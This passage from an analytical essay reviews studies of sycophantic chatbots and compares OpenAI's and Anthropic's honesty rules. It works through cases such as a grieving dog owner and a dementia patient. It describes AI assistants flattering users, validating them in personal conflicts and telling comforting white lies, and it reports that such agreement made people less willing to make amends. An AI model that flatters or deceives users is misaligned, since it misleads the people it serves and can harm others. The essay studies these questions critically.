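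Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss three policy questions with one of the four versions of their model. One question was whether a four-day working week should become standard. On five-point scales, the accuracy-first version scored 3.66 for respectfulness, compared with 4.47 for the version told to agree. It scored 3.73 for trustworthiness, compared with 4.26 for the model without special instructions.

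The policy questions had no correct answers, so users got little benefit from the model's greater accuracy, and their reactions don't necessarily show that people dislike the truth. The instructions changed the model's tone as well as how often it disagreed, so people may have objected to being contradicted, or only to how the model did it.

There also seems to be a limit to how much agreement people want, and ordinary assistants may already be close to it for most users. In Naveed and Fain's study, the versions told to be supportive or to agree did not get significantly better ratings than the ordinary model. Conlon and Schwardmann's 1,500 participants found an especially sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again for a later task, although this difference could be due to chance.

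The preference for agreement is clearer when the subject is personal. Lee describes an experiment by Braden Hall and William Hart in which 438 people discussed their own relationship problems with a chatbot. People whose chatbot validated their views enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again, but those whose chatbot challenged them felt they had learned more and wrote longer, more thoughtful messages. People responded to an ordinary chatbot much as they did to the validating one.

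People who like a sycophantic assistant often don't realise that it is sycophantic, so their preference doesn't show that they choose comfort over truth. Cheng and colleagues report that participants frequently called such models "objective", "fair" or "honest". These users are like Sunstein's father, who was happy to hear that he just had headaches but had not asked for a comforting lie. To find out whether people want such lies, researchers could explain the difference between an assistant that gives its real assessment and one that says whatever will make the user feel best, then let people choose between them.

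### What agreement does to people

In the most realistic of three experiments by Cheng and colleagues, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI that either took their side or disapproved of what they had done. On seven-point scales, people whose AI took their side felt about 1.0 point more in the right and were about 0.5 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict. In an exploratory analysis of these letters, about 50% of those whose AI had taken their side apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those whose AI had disapproved.

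Comfort of this kind can therefore harm someone outside the conversation. Replies that took the user's side were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain the effect.

Neither a friendlier style nor telling people that the advice came from a human instead of an AI made a significant difference to how strongly they felt they were in the right or how much they wanted to make amends. The agreement itself mattered, which suggests that an assistant could be gentle without making users more certain that they are right.

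The experiments had no group that got neutral replies, because people tended to take those as approval, and no group that never talked to an AI. So we can't tell whether the agreeable AI made people less willing to apologise, the disapproving AI made them more willing, or both.

Conlon and Schwardmann compared people who talked to a chatbot before making a decision with people who decided without one. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Without a chatbot, those leaning in opposite directions made decisions about 1.03 standard deviations apart on average. After a conversation with an ordinary chatbot, the gap was about 0.22 standard deviations smaller. The chatbot moved people away from what they already wanted to do, even though it mostly gave arguments for it. In a survey of 249 researchers, 82% had predicted the opposite. With an especially sycophantic chatbot, the gap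 was about the same as with no chatbot.

A likely explanation is that people expect some flattery and discount it, like the cancer patient in Chongqing who believed only 40% of what doctors say. If a chatbot that nearly always gives three reasons in favour and one against instead gives two of each, an experienced user can take that as a warning. In support of this, people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leaning than those who used it less often.

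Users may find it harder to discount flattery about themselves. Someone who has quarrelled with a sister badly wants to be the one who was wronged, while someone deciding how to invest has little reason to hope for a particular answer. In one of the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people who thought a sycophantic adviser was objective were the most affected by it. The two sets of results are therefore compatible, since agreeable advice may do little harm to impersonal decisions but more to people's judgement of their own conduct.

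The harm from flattery is not always easy to detect. Naveed and Fain's participants changed their opinions at about the same rate whichever version of the model they talked to. They became less confident in 14% of discussions with the accuracy-first version and 4% with the ordinary model, though this result was less certain once the researchers allowed for the number of tests they had run. In a second study, 198 people wrote two emails, such as a complaint about receiving the wrong headphones, and revised them after getting feedback. The final emails were about equally good whichever version gave the feedback. However, a short email leaves little room for improvement, so flattery could still do more damage to longer writing, such as a novel.

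The benefits in these studies are mostly pleasant feelings during or just after a conversation, such as enjoyment and a sense of being respected. These feelings matter, and on a hedonistic view of wellbeing they are good in themselves. But none of these experiments measured loneliness, or whether people who felt heard by an AI were happier months later. The evidence about dependence is also thin. Cheng and colleagues mention dependence in their title, but they measured how likely people said they were to return to the same adviser, which people can do without being dependent on it.

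A rating given after one reply can be a poor guide to how someone feels over a longer period. Suppose a woman quarrels with her sister, and an assistant tells her she was right. Her mood improves by 2 points that evening, and she rates the reply highly. But she puts off apologising, so the quarrel lasts three weeks longer and lowers her mood by half a point a day. She loses 10.5 points in all, but her rating reflects only the 2 she gained. If her sister is cruel to her, though, three weeks without contact may do her good, making the agreeable reply better in the long run too. To find out which case is more common, researchers would have to randomly assign people to more or less agreeable assistants for several months and ask about their moods and relationships throughout.

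## Whether AI assistants should comfort, inform or stay silent

OpenAI and Anthropic both rule out white lies in their published honesty rules for their AI models. Most people are less strict, judging by Levine's experiments.

The Model Spec, OpenAI's public document about how its models should behave, states in its 27 October 2025 version that even white lies that make the other person feel better "are not allowed" (OpenAI, 2025). In one example, a user who has cheated on their girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive them. The model must not say it is sure she will. It can sympathise, admit that it can't predict her response, and offer to talk about how people rebuild trust.

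OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two later updates to the Model Spec, in December 2025 and August 2026, and neither summary mentions a change to the rule on lying. But OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the rule a little differently, saying that models should be polite without telling white lies "that could amount to sycophancy" and be against the user's best interest. This could be read as permitting white lies that don't harm the user.

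*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 21 January 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its Claude models. It gives the example of saying you love a gift that you dislike. Many people think this is fine, but Anthropic writes that "Claude should not even tell white lies of this kind". Honesty is not one of the constitution's absolute rules, but Anthropic wants it to work almost like one.

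The two companies differ more over withholding and over who can ask for a lie.

| | OpenAI, October 2025 | Anthropic, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **White lies** | Forbidden by default | Forbidden |
| **Deliberately leaving a truth unsaid** | Counts as lying if the truth would materially change the user's understanding | Often allowed, but not as a way to create a false impression |
| **A user asks the model to lie to them** | Allowed if the request is explicit | Allowed, because both sides know that the lie is not a sincere claim |
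| **A business asks the model to lie to its customers** | Allowed if the instruction is explicit, though the business may be breaking OpenAI's usage policies | Forbidden if it could deceive the customer, but the business can have the model decline to answer |

A company could therefore build a bereavement chatbot on an OpenAI model and instruct it to tell white lies, if the usage policies allowed it. Anthropic's rules would forbid that instruction.

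OpenAI is stricter about silence. In another of its examples, a user asks for an opinion of a haiku that doesn't have the traditional five, seven and five syllables. A reply that praises the poem without mentioning this breaks the rules, even if the praise is sincere. Ben's remark that the dialogue in Anna's novel was very funny would break the rules for the same reason.

Both documents describe the companies' aims. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully match the Model Spec, and the tests of sycophancy show how far models can fall short of such aims.

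### A thousand owners ask about their dogs

An AI model gets similar questions from a huge number of people, so a habit of lying to some of them amounts to a policy, whereas a friend who tells a white lie makes one decision about one person. Anthropic suggests choosing a reply by imagining that 1,000 different users sent the same message and working out the best response to all of them. The company uses this exercise mainly for requests that might be dangerous, but it also helps in thinking about white lies.

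Suppose 1,000 people whose dogs have died ask an assistant whether an earlier visit to the vet would have saved their dog. It would have saved 300 of the dogs and made no difference to the other 700. Suppose also that each owner feels 100p points of guilt, where p is how likely they think it is that they could have saved the dog.

If the assistant always tells the truth, 700 owners feel no guilt and 300 feel 100 points each, for a total of 30,000 points. If it instead tells every owner that nothing would have helped, and the owners know that it does this, its answer gives them no information. Each still thinks there is a 30% chance that they could have saved their dog and feels 30 points of guilt, so the total is again 30,000. The lie only moves some of the guilt from owners who could have saved their dogs to owners who couldn't.

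The total would change if guilt did not rise in a straight line. Ruth, the imaginary patient who refused a useless test, found uncertainty fairly easy to bear. An owner like her would feel 100 × 0.3² = 9 points of guilt at a 30% chance, so 1,000 such owners would feel a total of 9,000 points and be much better off not knowing. But the assistant could give them the same benefit by openly declining to answer this question for anyone, because owners would learn no more from a refusal everyone receives than from silence.

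So a policy of white lies comforts people more than silence does only while they don't know about the policy. This is a good argument against white lies by a widely used assistant, but it is incomplete, because most users never read the rules and a lying assistant could probably fool many of them for some time. Still, some pet owners would hear a different answer from their vet, and the policy would be hard to keep secret from millions of people. Anthropic makes a similar point when it says Claude is in "an unusually repeated game", where a lie that seems kind in one conversation can damage trust in all the others.

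Before ChatGPT existed, *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) warned that a single system could tell personalised lies to millions of people. It also pointed out that people who can't tell an AI's true statements from its false ones can protect themselves from the false ones only by disbelieving both.

They give two reasons for holding AI to a stricter standard than people. First, punishments for lying often depend on an intention to deceive, which is hard to establish for an AI, and nobody can hold a model personally liable as they could an employee. Second, a strict standard may have fewer drawbacks for AI, because developers can monitor an AI more closely than anyone could monitor a person, and people may care less about protecting a machine's right to lie.

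Evans and colleagues propose a standard that judges an AI by what it states rather than by whether the statement does harm. Harm is hard to trace, and people who never realise they have been deceived won't report it. Someone who believes a white lie, for example, sees no reason to complain.

Evans and colleagues define a lie as a false statement selected for the *speaker's* benefit, so a falsehood told purely to spare the hearer may not count as a lie. Even with a kind motive, it would violate their main proposal that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods". These are statements that an AI of its time should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. However, they accept that later standards might also consider harm, which could allow harmless white lies.

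People also say they want the truth, but this is a weaker argument for a strict rule than it sounds. In the study by Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, the truthfulness people asked for was mostly factual accuracy. Only 9% asked for honesty, which the researchers counted separately. Some respondents did want the truth even if "it hurts", but they were mostly objecting to political correctness and censorship. Another respondent wrote that, although AI has no feelings, "a false compassion would go a long way". That person was asking the AI to pretend to care, and might still have wanted accurate answers to questions about their own life.

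### The case for exceptions

Someone can support a strict honesty rule for AI without condemning people who tell white lies. In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, the blogger thezvi describes following a strict code of honesty and welcomes others who do the same, but accepts that many good people tell white lies more freely. This leaves open whether an AI should ever have the same freedom.

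Defenders of white lies usually start with truths that are painful and useless. If an owner's dog has died and she will never have another, learning that an earlier vet visit would have saved the dog may only make her feel guilty. Most of Levine's participants accepted lying in such cases, even when they imagined being the person deceived. On this view, an assistant that insists on the truth puts its own honesty ahead of the user's interests.

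An assistant is badly placed to judge whether a truth is useless, because it may know only what the owner has typed in the last ten minutes. She may have a second dog at home, or be about to adopt one. A friend would know this, and would see her again if the lie caused problems. Levine's results also don't show that people prefer a lie to tactful silence, which an assistant can often offer instead.

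A user can also ask only for comfort, for example by typing "just tell me it wasn't my fault, even if it was". Refusing such a request seems pedantic. Both companies can allow the comforting reply, because the user knows what kind of answer to expect. Some people may find it soothing, as they would a sympathetic line in a song.

A request for reassurance can cause problems when the answer comes much later. Suppose a user tells an assistant in March to always reassure him about his health, then asks in November about a mole that has changed shape. He may have forgotten the instruction and take "that sounds harmless" as a sincere opinion. A sensible assistant would apply the March request only to its tone and give him a true answer about the mole.

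Defenders of white lies could also appeal to Anthropic's definition of deception, which covers creating false beliefs that people haven't consented to and "wouldn't consent to if they understood what was happening". Many of Levine's participants apparently would consent to a lie about a painful and useless truth, so lying to them might not count as deception. But the constitution separately requires Claude to sincerely assert only what it believes to be true, which rules out the lie anyway. That seems sensible, since otherwise Claude would have to guess which users would have consented, and wouldn't find out when it had guessed wrong.

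Dementia care is probably the best case for an exception. Suppose a woman with severe dementia asks every afternoon when her husband will be home. He died ten years ago, and each time her carers tell her so, she grieves as if hearing it for the first time. By evening she has forgotten, so the truth hurts her every day without helping her understand her situation. Carers who tell her he is at work would say they are responding to her distress, and that the honest answer is cruel.

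The usual objections to lying are weaker when a woman with dementia asks about her dead husband, because she is unlikely to discover the lie and won't remember enough to lose trust. But a carer or an assistant can often avoid choosing between the lie and the truth by asking what her husband is like, or by saying that she must miss him. If she asks directly whether he is dead, there may be no answer that is both kind and honest. It is reasonable to leave that decision to people who know her and can see her face. An assistant that sees only text may not be able to tell whether it is talking to someone with dementia or to a tired widow who would be horrified to be lied to.

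*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) describes AI systems that model what a person believes. Such a system can choose an explanation by working out how the person's beliefs differ from its own and what would bring them closer together. The same methods can also help a system lie, because a system that can predict which statements will correct someone's beliefs can also predict which will mislead them.

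Sreedharan and colleagues describe white lies as part of the glue that holds human society together, but they think it unclear whether we want AI to tell them, and they warn that people can exploit trust. They don't claim that AI would tell better white lies than people do. An enthusiast could argue that it would, because it could work out which falsehood would comfort someone and how likely they were to see through it. But a system that can do this for a grieving user can also work out which falsehood will keep her paying for a subscription, and she would have no way to tell which it had chosen.

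### When the user does not want to know

Many people avoid painful information, but this is no direct evidence that they want assistants to tell them comforting lies. For example, the Germans who did not want to know when they will die were declining to hear the truth, without asking anyone for a false but reassuring answer.

Someone who believes a comforting lie also has no reason to seek the truth later, while someone who was told nothing can still change their mind. A person who hasn't taken a test for Huntington's disease knows they might have the gene, and new symptoms may persuade them to get tested. If a trusted source has falsely told them that they definitely don't have it, they may dismiss those symptoms as clumsiness.

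So a wish not to know is a reason to withhold information, and often a reason to ask first. Anthropic recommends something like this for a user with a difficult diagnosis, who may want to talk about it without hearing how likely a treatment is to succeed. Claude "may need to gently get a sense" of what the person wants to know. OpenAI's rule seems stricter, because only explicit instructions can override it. If a frightened user seems to be avoiding the prognosis, Claude could follow her lead. If the prognosis would materially change her understanding, an OpenAI model would have to share it unless she said she didn't want to hear it.

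A model that relies on hints will sometimes withhold something the user wanted to hear but was afraid to ask about, while one that waits for an explicit instruction will sometimes reveal what the user was trying to avoid. Asking the user first reduces both risks, as long as the assistant, like a careful doctor, asks when the news is good as well as when it is bad.

OpenAI uses the same reasoning to protect confidential instructions. If a user asks whether a model's instructions contain a particular word, the model should refuse to answer even when they don't, so that a refusal reveals nothing. An assistant could treat medical results similarly. If a user uploads a pathology report and asks what the abbreviations mean, the assistant could explain them and offer to discuss what the results usually mean for treatment and outlook. If it makes this offer whether the results are good or bad, the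 user can decline without learning anything from the offer.

Declining that offer should not bind the user forever. If she asks a week later whether the cancer has spread, she has changed her mind. The assistant can check that she wants a full answer, but if the report shows that the cancer has spread, the assistant can't honestly tell her that the report is unclear.

### When danger overrides silence

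A wish not to know counts for less when someone could still prevent serious harm and would need the information to do so. The information is then usually more useful to the person who declined it. A man might say he doesn't want to hear anything frightening and then mention crushing chest pain and a numb left arm. When he made that request, he presumably wasn't thinking of a heart attack that doctors could treat in the next hour.

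A person's wish not to know something is not a good enough reason to leave someone else in danger. Suppose an assistant has seen the positive HIV test result of a man who doesn't want to know it. The assistant should at least tell him that his partner could be at risk and that he needs to speak to a doctor before they have sex again, even though he would probably guess the result from that.

An assistant can often warn a user without telling him everything. "Please get that mole looked at this week" may protect him just as well as an estimate of the chance that it is melanoma would, and he can still ask for the estimate if he wants it. But the warning must be strong enough to make him act. If he replies that he will wait until after the summer, the assistant should explain why waiting is dangerous, even though this will frighten him.

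The developers' rules cover the most serious cases. Anthropic wants Claude by default to give basic safety information or point users to emergency services when there is a risk to human life, whatever a business has instructed. OpenAI promises users of its own products, such as ChatGPT, easy access to "trustworthy safety-critical information". In its October 2025 update, OpenAI added that when users show signs of delusions or mania, models should acknowledge their feelings without reinforcing harmful or inaccurate ideas. Agreeing with a man who believes his neighbours are poisoning him might calm him, but it could also lead him to attack them.

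Neither rule clearly covers a serious risk that is years away, such as one from a gene that a user's sister may share. Because the risk isn't immediate, the assistant can tell the user that the result could matter to her family and suggest a genetic counsellor, without going into what it means for the user herself.

### One dog and four replies

One of the 300 owners who could have saved their dogs noticed on a Thursday that hers had stopped eating and seemed tired. She waited until Monday to see the vet, and the dog died that night of an infected womb. An operation on Thursday would have saved the dog. The owner asks an assistant, "Would it have made a difference if I'd gone earlier?"

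| Reply | What the assistant might write | What the owner learns |
|---|---|---|
| **False "no"** | "No. Nothing you did would have changed this." | Something false |
| **Silence** | "I'm so sorry. What was she like?" | Nothing, unless she reads something into it |
| **Blunt "yes"** | "Yes. Surgery on Thursday would have saved her." | The truth about the delay |
| **True answer with context** | "Yes, I think surgery on Thursday would have saved her. But the early signs look a lot like an upset stomach, and it's common to wait a few days. You couldn't see then what you can see now." | The truth about the delay, and why it was an understandable mistake |

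The false "no" will probably make her feel best that evening. But she may read about the disease later, or the vet may mention at the next visit that it was a pity she hadn't come in sooner. She would then have to cope with the guilt and having been deceived. If she believes the lie and gets another dog, she may again wait four days when it stops eating.

Silence works badly when an owner asks directly whether she could have saved her dog. If the assistant reassures only the owners who could have done nothing and changes the subject with the others, an attentive owner will work out that a change of subject means "yes". A less attentive one may take the assistant's sympathy as a "no". It would be better to ask every owner, blameless or not, whether she wants to go through what happened medically or would rather just talk about her dog. Her wording also matters, because "It wouldn't have made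 any difference, would it?" sounds more like a request for comfort than "I need to know whether I could have saved her" does.

The blunt "yes" is true but leaves out facts she needs to judge herself fairly. She may conclude that she was negligent, when in fact she made a mistake that many careful owners would have made. The fuller answer is kinder and gives her a more accurate picture.

The context has to be true as well. If the dog had been howling in pain since Thursday, the assistant couldn't honestly write that the signs were easy to miss. "You did everything you could" would be false in either case, but an assistant trained on people's approval might add it. A real assistant would have only the owner's account to go on, so it would often have to say "probably" where the one in this example can say "yes".

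Anthropic discusses an almost identical case, in which a pet has died of a preventable illness. It writes that Claude "shouldn't necessarily state that nothing could have been done", which is oddly weak, since saying so would be a lie. It suggests that Claude point out that the situation is clearer in hindsight than it was to the owner at the time, and that their grief reflects how much they cared.

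Both may be true, but neither answers the question. Anthropic also forbids Claude to create false impressions by "selective emphasis", but in this case it recommends choosing what to emphasise. The rule and the recommendation are consistent only if the owner doesn't come to believe that an earlier visit would have been useless. A good check is to imagine her repeating the reply to her vet. If she would say, "So it wouldn't have helped," the assistant has misled her, even if every sentence was true.

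### If only feelings count, and if knowledge counts too

If hedonism about wellbeing is correct, the best reply for the owner is the one that leaves her feeling better over the rest of her life. Suppose that a true answer with context causes 40 points of distress in total and a blunt "yes" causes 60. A false "no" causes 10 if she never finds out and 90 if she does. If q is the chance that she finds out, the lie is better for her when

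10(1 − q) + 90q < 40

which means when q is below 37.5%. If the lie also makes her 10% more likely to lose another dog in the same way, at a cost of 200 points, it adds 20 points on average and is better only when q is below 12.5%. These figures are invented, but they show that a hedonist can't simply recommend whatever feels best that evening.

If knowledge is good for people in itself, the lie also harms her by leaving her with a false belief about something that matters to her. Suppose she will never find out and never have another dog. The lie then spares her 30 points of distress compared with the true answer, so it is better for her only if understanding what happened is worth less than that. Someone who values knowledge for its own sake can still accept that the truth sometimes hurts too much to be worth having.

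The two views agree on most of the practical advice. On both, a true answer with context is better than a blunt "yes" because it hurts less and explains more, and the assistant shouldn't tell a lie that she will probably see through. If she has another dog that could get the same infection, both views support telling her. If she has said that she doesn't want to know and nobody is in danger, both can support silence, though someone who values knowledge has more reason to let her know that she can ask later.

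They disagree about the owner who will never find out and has no use for the truth. A hedonist has to accept that the false "no" would be best for her. But the assistant can't restrict its lie to owners like her, because it gets the same message from people who are about to get a new puppy and could use the truth. If it often can't tell these owners apart, even a hedonist may prefer a rule against lying to any of them.
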